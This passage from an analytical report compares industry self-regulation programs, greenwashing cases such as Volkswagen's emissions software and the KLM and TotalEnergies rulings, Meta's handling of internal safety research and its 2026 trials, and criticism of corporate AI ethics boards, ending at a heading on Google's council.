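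This figure depends heavily on the method. Member plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The benefit appears only after correcting for the kinds of companies that joined. The correction implies that, without the program, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at other plants. The result was only weakly significant, and a second method, which matched members with similar nonmembers, gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, but perhaps far fewer than the headline figure.

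Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for why the program did more to improve safety than to cut pollution. An accident exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and managers can prevent some accidents just by being more careful. Workers help because they don't want to get hurt. Cutting pollution often takes expensive new equipment, and the law did not restrict some of the chemicals, so a company could save money by continuing to release them.

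### The move to outside certification

The industry responded to criticism by changing the program. A reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) said that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security program included outside verification. From 2005, all members needed outside certification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says his research with Lenox directly helped the program improve, and he cites a federal report.

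Researchers have not detected a benefit from certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no clear effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no clear effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Either study could have missed a small benefit, especially the one on accidents, which are rare.

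Certification auditors may also have checked companies' procedures when they should have checked their pollution. An auditor who confirms that a company has procedures for reducing pollution can approve it even in a year when its pollution rises.

### Conditions for effective self-regulation

Several differences between the two programs could explain why INPO has the better reputation. The figures for nuclear sites and utilities come from World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

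| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before certification |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Yes, after Three Mile Island | Yes, after Bhopal |
| Sanctions | Poor ratings that peers see, insurance costs, possible action by the NRC | Mostly peer pressure, with no expulsions when King and Lenox wrote |
| Measurable standards | Ratings from visiting inspectors | Self-assessment, with no required level of emissions |
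| Few members | 26 utilities with 66 sites | 130 to 160 companies in King and Lenox's sample |
| Regulator in reserve | The NRC, which could close a plant | Safety and pollution agencies, but some emissions were unregulated |

**Shared fate** existed in both industries, so it can't explain the difference between them. It can also lead an industry to improve its image instead of reducing the danger. Barnett and King found that after Responsible Care began, an average accident barely affected other companies' share prices. They suspect openness helped, because members held thousands of plant tours and explained their precautions. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said his earlier fears were gone. But membership did not make companies cut pollution any faster, so the program seems to have protected the industry's reputation better than the air and water.

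Sanctions matter because of free riders. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution* argues that most companies' willingness to comply may depend on forcing the few that would otherwise cheat to follow the code. Responsible Care had little power to force compliance. INPO had more, but even its worst rating did not change Peach Bottom's management.

Measurable standards helped less than one might expect. The public could look up chemical plants' emissions throughout the 1990s, yet members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, did not improve faster than other companies. Measurement probably helps only if someone is able and willing to punish a bad result. INPO's experience also shows that a rating can rise while a serious problem goes unnoticed.

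When an industry body has few members, they can monitor each other more easily, and each has more to lose from a disaster. But they can also agree to keep quiet. Frontier AI has only a few leading companies, some of which belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, so both outcomes are possible there too.

The best-supported condition for effective self-regulation is a government regulator that can step in. Managers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant resisted INPO, the industry's self-regulatory body, for years and lost their jobs only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant. When the Deepwater Horizon commission considered a similar body for the oil industry, its co-chairman Bill Reilly said it would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

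INPO and Responsible Care differed on most of these conditions, so comparing them can't show how much each one mattered. The contrast between accidents and pollution *within* Responsible Care is more informative, because it concerns the same program and many of the same companies. It suggests a further condition, that companies have a financial incentive to keep their promises. Nuclear utilities also had this incentive. Peach Bottom's owner spent an extra $5 million a month on replacement electricity while the plant was idle. A chemical plant that releases a legal pollutant, by contrast, can keep making money.

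## How greenwashing has been exposed

A regulator can act on a misleading claim only after someone has noticed it. In recent years engineers, a dismissed executive, journalists and campaign groups have challenged well-known environmental claims, and each needed a different kind of evidence.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars on the road

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the exhaust limits in official laboratory tests, where a car runs on rollers through a fixed routine. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to know what such cars emitted in ordinary driving. Engineers at West Virginia University first heard about the project in November 2012. They proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to conference slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

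Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) used portable instruments to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars driven along set routes in California. One car also covered nearly 4,000 kilometers, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* notes that two of the three cars were also tested in the state regulator's laboratory.

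WVU Today (2015) reported that, in road tests, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the federal limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. These readings did not prove cheating, because real roads have hills and traffic that the laboratory test leaves out, and any single car may have a fault. But the high emissions appeared in cars with two different pollution control systems, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, which made one faulty part an unlikely explanation.

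The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's regulator investigated. Their own checks had missed the problem, partly because the EPA tested only a few dozen cars on the road each year. In September 2015, after the two agencies made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that its software detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The EPA issued a notice of violation on September 18, sixteen months after the engineers' report and about seven years after the first of these cars went on sale.

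Volkswagen's high emissions readings on the road could have had an innocent explanation, but software that detected the test and reduced emissions controls outside it showed that the company had cheated. Light cigarettes had also done well in a predictable machine test, but they delivered more in use because of how people smoked them, whereas Volkswagen had programmed its cars to perform differently on the road. The scandal cost the company more than €30 billion in fines, recalls and compensation.

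### Desiree Fixler and DWS

No instrument can measure whether an investment fund's green claims are true. DWS, a fund manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, advertised itself as a leader in ESG investing, which considers environmental, social and governance matters when choosing what to buy. People outside the firm had little way to see whether its staff did this.

DWS fired its head of sustainability, Desiree Fixler, in March 2021, just before it published its annual report for 2020, according to ESG Today's *SEC Fines Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS $19 Million Following Greenwashing Investigation*. She alleged that the annual report misrepresented how much of the company's money it invested using ESG criteria. Her allegations led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to open an investigation, and prosecutors in Frankfurt opened another.

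On May 31, 2022, about 50 officials raided the Frankfurt offices of DWS and its parent, and a day later DWS announced that its chief executive was leaving, Morningstar reported. DWS shares fell 5.3% on the day of the raid, and the company stood by its denial, according to Fortune (2022).

The American case ended in September 2023. The SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023) announced penalties for two separate matters, including $19 million for the ESG claims. Banking Dive's *DWS to pay $25M to settle SEC’s ESG, AML probes* calls the $19 million the largest greenwashing penalty regulators had ordered up to then. The German case ended in April 2025, four years after the annual report, with a fine of €25 million. TerraDaily's *German asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025) reports that prosecutors found phrases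 such as "ESG is an integral part of our DNA" did not match reality, and that DWS accepted the fine and admitted its marketing had been "sometimes exuberant".

The authorities compared what DWS said about its procedures with the procedures it had, which is much easier than deciding how green a fund should be. They did not have to prove that DWS had lied. The raid had followed suspicions of investment fraud, but the German fine was for "negligent infringement", as ESG Dive reports.

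DWS was worth several billion euros, so the fall in its share price on the day of the raid cost its owners more, at least temporarily, than the two ESG penalties combined. Fixler had lost her job before the raid and the penalties. Few employees will take that risk, though Frances Haugen took a similar risk at Facebook in the same year as Fixler.

### Journalists, scientists and Verra's carbon credits

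Verra is a nonprofit that sets the rules under which forest projects sell carbon credits. Each credit is supposed to represent one ton of carbon dioxide that stayed out of the air because the project protected trees. Companies buy credits to offset their emissions, and some then call their products "carbon neutral".

A project earns credits for trees that would have been lost without it, but nobody can observe how many that is. Suppose a hypothetical project predicts that 1,000 hectares a year would be lost without it. After it starts, only 100 hectares a year are lost, so it sells credits for the other 900. If the loss without the project would actually have been 200 hectares, it saved only 100, and eight of every nine credits represent no forest saved.

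In January 2023, after a nine-month investigation, The Guardian, the German weekly Die Zeit and the investigative group SourceMaterial reported that more than 90% of Verra's rainforest credits were probably "phantom credits" of this kind, according to a summary in Society of Environmental Journalists' *Over 90% of Rainforest Carbon Offsets By Top Provider Worthless* (2023). SourceMaterial's *The Carbon Con* says the analysis covered nearly 100 million credits. According to News Media Association's *Carbon Offsetting*, the journalists relied on scientists' studies, including a 2022 University of Cambridge analysis, which found that projects had overstated the threat to their forests by about 400% on average. The invented example uses the same figure. The reporters also visited a project in Peru and found evidence of forced evictions, which studies of tree cover would not have revealed.

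The studies used synthetic control, a method in which researchers combine several unprotected areas so that together they resemble the project's forest before the project began. They then measure how much forest the combined area loses and treat this as the amount the project's forest would have lost without the project.

Verra replied that the method ignores local causes of deforestation and therefore badly misjudges what projects achieve, and on January 31 it published a technical review disputing the article and the three studies behind it (Verra, 2023). The objection is a good one for a single project, since a new road or sawmill nearby could put its forest in more danger than similar forests elsewhere. But it would justify most of the credits only if the unmeasured dangers were much greater than the measured ones at most of the projects. Developers might choose forests under unusual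 threat, though they also have a reason to choose forests that few people want to cut, because those are cheap to protect.

Die Zeit, which Verra quotes to dispute it, wrote that the researchers had examined 29 of 87 certified projects, so the 90% figure may not hold for the rest. The delay between claim and exposure also varies, because each project began selling credits at a different time. The articles carried no penalty, since newspapers can damage a certifier's reputation but cannot fine it.

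### KLM in Amsterdam

European consumer law lets campaign groups challenge misleading advertisements in court and requires advertisers to prove that their claims are true. In July 2022 the Dutch group Fossielvrij (Fossil Free) sued the airline KLM over 19 statements, many from KLM's "Fly Responsibly" campaign. Peters & Peters' *Dutch court rules KLM breached consumer laws with misleading environmental claims* reports that the Dutch advertising watchdog had already ruled against KLM that April.

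In March 2024, the District Court of Amsterdam (2024) found 15 of the statements misleading. One was an airport billboard that showed a child on a swing and invited travelers to join KLM in creating "a more sustainable future", without explaining how flying with KLM would do that. Another called the first passenger flight on synthetic kerosene an important milestone, but KLM told the judges that it had made no more such flights and had none planned. A third called alternative jet fuel a "promising solution", though by KLM's own account it covered less than 1% of the airline's fuel. KLM also sold a service named CO2ZERO, through which passengers paid toward tree planting or cleaner fuel. The court objected that neither brought a flight's emissions close to zero.

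The court did not rule against the other four statements. One was a chart of KLM's falling emissions, and Fossielvrij had not shown that the chart was wrong. Two made no claim about KLM or its flights that could mislead anyone. The fourth was addressed to businesses, which this law does not protect.

Fossielvrij got little beyond the declaration. It had asked for a ban, corrections in five newspapers and €100,000 for each breach. The court refused, mainly because KLM had already dropped the advertisements. It also refused to make KLM warn customers that flying is not sustainable. KLM may keep advertising flights and may use the word "sustainable" if it explains what the word means. Less than two years after the suit began, the court ordered KLM to pay €18,211.53 in legal costs.

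### TotalEnergies in Paris

The French oil company Total renamed itself TotalEnergies in May 2021 and ran a large campaign about its ambition to reach carbon neutrality by 2050. Greenpeace France, Friends of the Earth France and Notre Affaire à Tous sued the company in March 2022. The Judicial Court of Paris (2025) ruled in October 2025, almost four and a half years after the campaign began.

The court concluded that TotalEnergies had misled consumers into believing it could become carbon neutral by 2050 while increasing its oil and gas production, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* (2025). The company argued that an "ambition" is a hope that commits it to nothing, but the judges answered that consumers see no difference between an ambition and a commitment. The company also argued that each business may define carbon neutrality for itself. But its own board had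 linked the goal to the Paris Agreement, under which neutrality means balancing global emissions against what forests and other sinks absorb.

Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025) describes the Paris court's ruling against TotalEnergies as the first to hold a major oil and gas company accountable for greenwashing its climate strategy. Jones Day's *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* (2025), from the law firm that defended the company, notes that the court found only three of 44 communications misleading. Both descriptions are accurate. The three messages appeared on the website where a subsidiary sells gas and electricity, one of them on a page headed "The 5 good reasons to choose us". The court set aside the company's manifesto, its social media posts about climate reports and other corporate messages because they were not directly connected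 to sales. It also dismissed the complaints about how the company described fossil gas and biofuels.

TotalEnergies had to remove only one of the three messages, because the other two were already gone from its website. It also had to link to the judgment for 180 days or pay up to €20,000 a day, according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Penalizes TotalEnergies for Deceptive Greenwashing Claims* (2025). It owed the three groups €39,000 in total, with €8,000 going to each group and €15,000 toward their legal costs.

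The judges considered what a customer would believe after reading the page. They expressly declined to ask whether TotalEnergies' ambitions contradicted its activities from the company's own point of view. The result may therefore seem odd, since TotalEnergies kept a large renewables business while BP retreated from its own.

### What the law now requires

A stricter European Union directive took effect on September 27, 2026 (Clancy, 2026, *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*). Companies may no longer describe products to consumers as "green" or "eco-friendly" without recognized proof of excellent environmental performance. The directive also bans calling a product "carbon neutral" because of offsets, however good they are (Ma, *ECGT green claims directive*). The dispute between Verra and its critics over forest offsets therefore no longer affects whether a product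 can carry that label.

In the EU, an environmental claim about the future, such as neutrality by 2050, now needs a detailed, realistic and funded public plan with measurable targets and dates. An independent expert must check the plan regularly (Valk, 2026, *EU tightens rules on forward-looking environmental claims*). The expert can judge whether a plan like BP's in 2020 is realistic, but not whether a future board will stick to it.

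Many governments were late in writing the directive into national law. Mondaq reports that in May 2026 the European Commission sent formal notices to 20 of them, including France and the Netherlands.

A companion law, the Green Claims Directive, was meant to set out how companies must prove specific claims. The Commission proposed it in March 2023, but in June 2025, three days before a final round of talks was due, it announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. It then offered to keep the proposal if very small businesses were exempt, but by then the member states' negotiators no longer had a mandate, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not withdraw Green Claims Directive if micro-enterprises are excluded*. The Commission still listed the proposal as pending in its program for 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green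 claims*. Companies therefore face a ban on unfounded claims without a clear way to prove true ones, as Gros (2026) describes in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*.

Canada has loosened its greenwashing rules. It had required companies to support claims about their whole business using an "internationally recognized methodology", and from June 2025 it let private parties bring greenwashing cases to a tribunal. Osler explains that a law in force since March 26, 2026 removed the methodology requirement and ended private cases under that provision. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, no private party had brought a case by the time the government proposed the change, and private parties can still bring cases under the general ban on misleading claims.

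### Whether companies respond by saying less

The Canadian government justified its retreat from the greenwashing rules by saying that they had created uncertainty for investors and in some cases "slowed or reversed efforts to protect the environment", as quoted in BD&P's *Budget 2025*. Lyon and Maxwell's model of selective disclosure predicts that penalties will silence some companies, but the government's justification is weak evidence that this happened in Canada.

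KLM maintained that its advertisements were lawful but withdrew them to "sit on the safe side". It told the court that it had stopped using all 19 statements, which would include the emissions chart that the judges found no fault with. The judges refused to ban "similar" advertisements partly because they worried that KLM, unsure what the ban covered, might say less than it needed to. TotalEnergies likewise told the Paris court that it had deleted most of the disputed messages since the suit began.

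When a company withdraws a misleading slogan, the law has worked. The public loses something only if the company also withdraws accurate information, and the cases of two defendants are not enough to show how often that happens.

### What made exposure possible

| | What people could measure | Who had access to it | What the gap cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Nitrogen oxides, against a legal limit | Anyone with a car and the instruments | Over €30 billion |
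| DWS | Its procedures, against its marketing | Staff, then investigators | $19 million and €25 million, besides the fall in its shares |
| Verra | Forest lost, against an estimate of what would have been lost | Researchers with data on tree cover | Reputation, but no penalty from the articles |
| KLM | Small savings in emissions, against broad promises | Readers of its website, then judges | €18,211.53 |
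| TotalEnergies | Its plans, against the usual meaning of "carbon neutral" | Readers of its website and reports | €39,000 |

Exposing greenwashing depended on an agreed way to measure a quantity, access to that quantity, and a rule that made it expensive for a company's claims to differ from the measurements. Only the Volkswagen case fully met all three conditions. Verra could keep disputing the findings because the calculation compares a real forest with a hypothetical one. Fossielvrij had plenty of evidence, much of it from KLM itself, but the rule it relied on cost the airline less than a small advertising campaign would.

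Access is the easiest of these to overlook. Volkswagen hid its software from two regulators for years, but it had sold its cars to the public, so it could not stop a few engineers from driving them.

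## Social media companies' safety claims and their internal research

Outsiders can't test a social network the way engineers tested Volkswagen's diesels, because the company holds the records of what people see and decides which of its surveys to publish. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave tens of thousands of pages of internal documents to Congress, the SEC and The Wall Street Journal. The Journal began publishing *The Facebook Files* that September, and Haugen testified to the Senate on October 5. Facebook renamed itself Meta later that month.

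### Teenagers on Instagram

In March 2021 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that research showed using social apps to connect with others could benefit mental health. That August, two senators asked the company for its own findings on young people. Facebook replied with a six-page letter that did not include its studies.

Researchers at Instagram, which Facebook owns, wrote on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The Wall Street Journal also reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram.

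Facebook's head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, replied that some of this work relied on only 40 teenagers and that none of it measured cause and effect. The company had wanted to hear teenagers' worst impressions of Instagram so that it could improve the app. The "one in three" figure also covered only girls who already had body image problems. If, hypothetically, 40% of girls had such problems, one in three of them would be about 13% of all girls. For 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety but not body image, more of the girls who had the problem thought Instagram helped than thought it made things worse.

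Raychoudhury was right about the missing denominator, though Facebook's own researchers had written the misleading headline. The small sample is a weaker defense, because other parts of the research surveyed thousands of people. Raychoudhury was also right that teenagers' opinions about what made them feel worse don't prove the cause, but neither do the opinions of the girls who thought Instagram helped. Even if Facebook did the research to improve, that doesn't explain why it left the research out of its letter to the senators.

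### Exemptions for prominent accounts

Facebook had told the public that its rules applied to everyone, but a program called cross-check gave politicians, celebrities and other prominent users special treatment. Staff who reviewed the practice in 2019 wrote, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." By 2020, the program covered 5.8 million accounts.

Facebook conceded that some criticism was fair but said that cross-check added a second review to avoid removing posts by mistake. That is a sensible precaution for an account with millions of followers, but according to the Journal, most of the posts that cross-check flagged never got a second review, so they stayed up. Facebook had also told its Oversight Board, an outside panel that rules on disputed posts, that the program affected only a small number of decisions. The board later said Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

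### How a 97% detection rate can mislead

Facebook reported that in the last quarter of 2020 its software found about 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user complained. In March 2021 its own staff estimated that the company was removing only 3% to 5% of hate speech on the platform, measured by how often people viewed it. Both figures can be correct, because they answer different questions:

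*published rate = removed posts that software found first ÷ all removed posts*

*removal rate = all removed posts ÷ all hateful posts*

The published rate leaves out every hateful post that nobody removed. In the invented example below, the company makes its complaint form longer in the second year, so fewer users complete it.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
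| Removed after software found them first | 3,880 | 3,880 |
| Removed after a user complained | 120 | 60 |
| Published rate | 97% | 98.5% |
| Removal rate | 4% | 3.9% |

About 96,000 hateful posts stay up each year, and the published rate improves even though the company removes fewer posts. The Journal reported that something similar happened at Facebook in 2019, when the company cut the time its reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made the software look more successful.

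Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, replied that removals were the wrong measure because the company also reduces how many people see a doubtful post. He preferred prevalence, the share of views that go to hate speech. Prevalence had fallen by almost half over three quarters, to about five views in every 10,000. At that rate, someone who views 200 posts a day would see hate speech about once every ten days. Prevalence is a much better measure than the 97% because people label a sample of everything users see, including posts the software missed. But the average can hide a small group who see hate speech constantly, and a low prevalence doesn't make the 97% less misleading.

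### Béjar, the 2025 whistleblowers and the unsealed documents

Arturo Béjar ran a user protection team at Facebook until 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021. On the day Haugen testified, he wrote to Zuckerberg and other executives that the company's prevalence figures missed much of what users went through. In one internal survey, one in eight Instagram users under 16 reported an unwanted sexual advance in the previous seven days. Béjar told the Senate about this finding in November 2023.

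Meta replied that a survey of users' perceptions and a count of rule-breaking posts measure different things. Béjar's complaint was about that difference. A message can frighten a 14-year-old without breaking a rule, and parents care more about whether their child was frightened. An expert witness made a related objection in New Mexico's child safety case against Meta. According to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he testified that Meta's enforcement reports reflect what the company is able to detect rather than how common the problems are.

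In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had restricted research on children's safety in virtual reality. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that strangers had propositioned his younger brother. Sattizahn said a manager then ordered the recording deleted. Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from selected examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on such topics since 2022. That figure indicates how much research Meta approved, but not whether researchers were free to look for harm.

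Two months later, a court filing by school districts and others suing social media companies became public in California. It describes a 2020 study, Project Mercury, in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta did not publish the result and ended the project. One employee worried that if the findings leaked, the company would look like the tobacco firms that had kept quiet about the harms of cigarettes. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. That may be true, since participants knew they had quit and may have expected to feel better. The plaintiffs also chose which documents to quote. But Meta could have repeated the study with a better method.

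### The trials of 2026

Juries and judges then weighed much of this material, with Meta's lawyers there to contest it.

| Case | Outcome | Sum | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety | Meta misled users and created a public nuisance | $375 million penalty, $567 million fund | Meta said in March that it would appeal the penalty |
| Los Angeles, one young woman | Meta and YouTube were negligent and failed to warn | $6 million, 70% of it from Meta | Meta appealed in July |
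| 47 states, child safety | Settlement during a federal trial | $16.68 billion | None, because the parties settled |
| New Mexico, privacy and content | 26 of 29 public statements were willfully deceptive | $25 billion | Meta has signaled an appeal, according to the state |

At the child safety trial in Santa Fe, Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff argued that the company had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that harmful content gets through. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," he told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). The jury disagreed in March, finding 75,000 violations and setting the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026) reports that the state had wanted about $2.1 billion.

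Judge Bryan Biedscheid added the $567 million fund in August. The First Judicial District Court's findings draw heavily on Meta's own research. In a 2019 internal test, teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sex. In 2022, staff reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. The judge also found that Meta's risk disclosures were too hard to locate, with no direct link from its home page to the site that holds its enforcement reports.

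Meta's experts testified that studies don't definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid gave more weight to the state's experts, and an appeals court may examine that choice, since the nuisance ruling depends on causation. The deception claim depends on it much less, because a company can mislead people about a risk while scientists still disagree about its size. Biedscheid also credited Meta with significantly improving its protections for teenagers during the lawsuit. He refused to appoint a monitor or order changes to Meta's algorithms.

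The Los Angeles case concerned a woman, known as Kaley, who had used social media compulsively since she was a small child. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages (Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). The jurors split ten to two on every question (Good Morning America, 2026). Meta responded that no single app can explain a teenager's mental health. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta filed a notice of appeal in July (Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

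These first sums were small for Meta. AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) noted that the company earned about $60 billion in 2025 and that investors seemed unconcerned by the $942 million it owed New Mexico. That amount is about six days' profit. Meta settled with the states on August 26. *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that the settlement interrupted a trial of 29 states' claims, so no jury ruled on them.

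The second New Mexico trial, in September, tested Facebook's public statements about hate speech, violence, misinformation and privacy one by one. The state questioned Zuckerberg about cross-check in a recorded deposition. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*, the jury counted 2.1 million violations, roughly the state's population, for each of 11 statements in major news outlets. For each of 15 statements in the company's own channels, it counted 1,386,648, an estimate of the state's Facebook users, bringing the total to 43,899,720.

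At $5,000 per violation, the penalty could have reached almost $219.5 billion. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that Judge Francis Mathew reduced it to $25 billion in October, or about $570 per violation. Mathew found that Facebook had continued making its promises after employees warned that it couldn't keep them. Meta objected that the state had not shown that any New Mexican saw, relied on or was harmed by the statements. The objection is a serious challenge to the size of the penalty, since few residents can have read all 11 news stories, but it doesn't show that the statements were true.

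The $25 billion covers misleading statements about hate speech, privacy and misinformation. The trial dealt largely with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained millions of Facebook users' data without their consent, according to MediaPost's *Jury Finds Meta Deceived Users About Privacy, Content Moderation* (2026).

### Why research can count against the company that does it

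Some of the most damaging evidence against Meta came from employees who were trying to understand the harm. Zuckerberg had warned in October 2021 that if people attack companies that study their own effects, other companies will conclude that it is safer not to do such research.

He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound up to a point. Suppose losing a lawsuit over a harmful product would cost a company $500 million. A company that never studied the harm might have a 20% chance of losing, while one that found the harm and changed nothing might have a 60% chance, because the plaintiffs can show that it knew.

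| | Cost of fixing the product | Chance of losing | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never studies the harm | – | 20% | $100 million |
| Finds the harm and changes nothing | – | 60% | $300 million |
| Finds the harm and fixes it cheaply | $50 million | 5% | $75 million |
| Finds the harm and fixes it at great cost | $200 million | 5% | $225 million |

With these invented numbers, research is profitable if the company can cheaply fix the problems it finds. But managers don't know how much a fix will cost before they commission the study, and a company that fears an expensive fix may prefer not to commission it. A frontier AI company that tests its own models for dangerous abilities faces a similar choice.

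Courts can weaken this incentive by holding companies liable for dangers they failed to investigate. Negligence, which the Los Angeles jury found, generally covers dangers a company should have known about as well as those it did know about. If companies that never researched those dangers lost in court as often as companies that did, doing the research would carry no extra legal risk.

Meta tightened its control over research after Haugen's disclosures. In October 2021 it barred most employees from some internal discussion groups about safety and elections. Documents from the 2025 whistleblowers show that in November 2021 its lawyers suggested running sensitive studies under attorney-client privilege, which can keep documents out of court, and avoiding words such as "illegal". In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that privilege did not protect advice from Meta's lawyers to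 block or limit findings about teenagers. Meta called the discussions routine and said nobody had deleted any findings.

In August 2024 outside researchers lost access too, when Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and academics see which posts were spreading. Meta replaced it with the Content Library, which had more data but stricter rules on who could use it. Biedscheid ordered Meta to keep the library open and put university review boards, rather than Meta, in charge of deciding which researchers qualify.

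Meta continued to study teenagers after Haugen had shown how its internal documents could be used. Biedscheid quoted internal presentations from August 2022 and June 2023. The evidence therefore better supports the charge that Meta tightened control over its research than the charge that it stopped doing research, though nobody outside the company can count the studies that managers decided not to start.

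The same problem distorts comparisons between companies. In a 2024 survey that the judge cited, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, against 50% for Instagram. A ranking of these companies by the number of damning studies in the public record may partly reflect how hard each one looked for harm.

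## AI ethics principles, boards and teams

Technology companies published principles for ethical AI, appointed advisory boards and hired ethics staff. *Technology Ethics in Action* (Green, McNealy and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of 36 prominent sets of AI principles, of which two dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Critics soon called much of this activity ethics-washing.

### The argument against company ethics

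Ben Wagner and Thomas Metzinger each made part of the case. Put together, it rests on four claims:

1. Ethics principles and boards don't bind the companies that adopt them.
2. Managers can overrule or remove employees who raise ethical objections.
3. Companies fund or join much of the outside debate and steer it away from firm limits.
4. Lawmakers put off binding rules while the debate goes on.

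Company ethics is useless if only the first claim is true, but harmful if the fourth is also true, because the public then gets a voluntary promise when it might otherwise have had a law.

Wagner saw this danger in the European Commission's plan to use the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights as the basis for AI ethics guidelines, which nobody can enforce in court. The charter already has legal force, so Wagner asked why the Commission didn't simply apply it to digital technology.

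But Wagner proposed six minimum conditions under which ethics work could be taken seriously. Outsiders should take part early and regularly, and someone independent should oversee the work. The organization should explain its decisions and keep a stable list of standards that it can justify. It should not use ethics as a substitute for rights, and it should state what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

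### Whether the European guidelines held off the law

The EU's expert group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to draft non-negotiable "red lines". Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that Metzinger and Bergmann's workshops proposed limits on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic face identification and covert AI systems. Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" throughout. Companies and their lobbying associations held 26 of the group's 52 seats.

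Academics as well as industry pressed for cuts. Metzinger and others had also written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming independent of people. The group reduced it to a footnote after the academics Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if it stayed.

There is some evidence that the guidelines delayed legislation. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, which suited companies that wanted no new rules. Yet the EU adopted a binding AI Act in 2024. It bans some forms of social scoring, restricts police use of live face recognition, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, but it doesn't cover military systems. Much of what Metzinger wanted therefore became law five years after the guidelines appeared. A delay of this length could have happened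 without ethics-washing, since the EU's data protection regulation took four years from proposal to adoption.

In 2019 Metzinger dismissed "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense, arguing that only people can be trustworthy. But in a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, he called Europe's basic idea exactly right, because ethically trustworthy technology could set Europe apart from American and Chinese competitors.

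In *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing* (2022), Peter Seele and Mario Schultz define machinewashing as misleading behavior about ethical AI, through words, images, omissions or the algorithm itself. They built a general model of it by listing the features of greenwashing and asking which carry over to AI. In their model, machinewashing goes further than greenwashing because companies may also use it to lobby covertly and prevent stricter regulation.

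The idea that an algorithm can mislead is useful. A bank's software might, for example, give a rejected borrower a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. But this isn't unique to AI, since Volkswagen's engine software also deceived regulators. Because Seele and Schultz started from the analogy with greenwashing, their model isn't independent evidence that the analogy holds. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) uses the same method, likening an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it to a sustainability pledge that changes nothing.

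### Google's nine-day council

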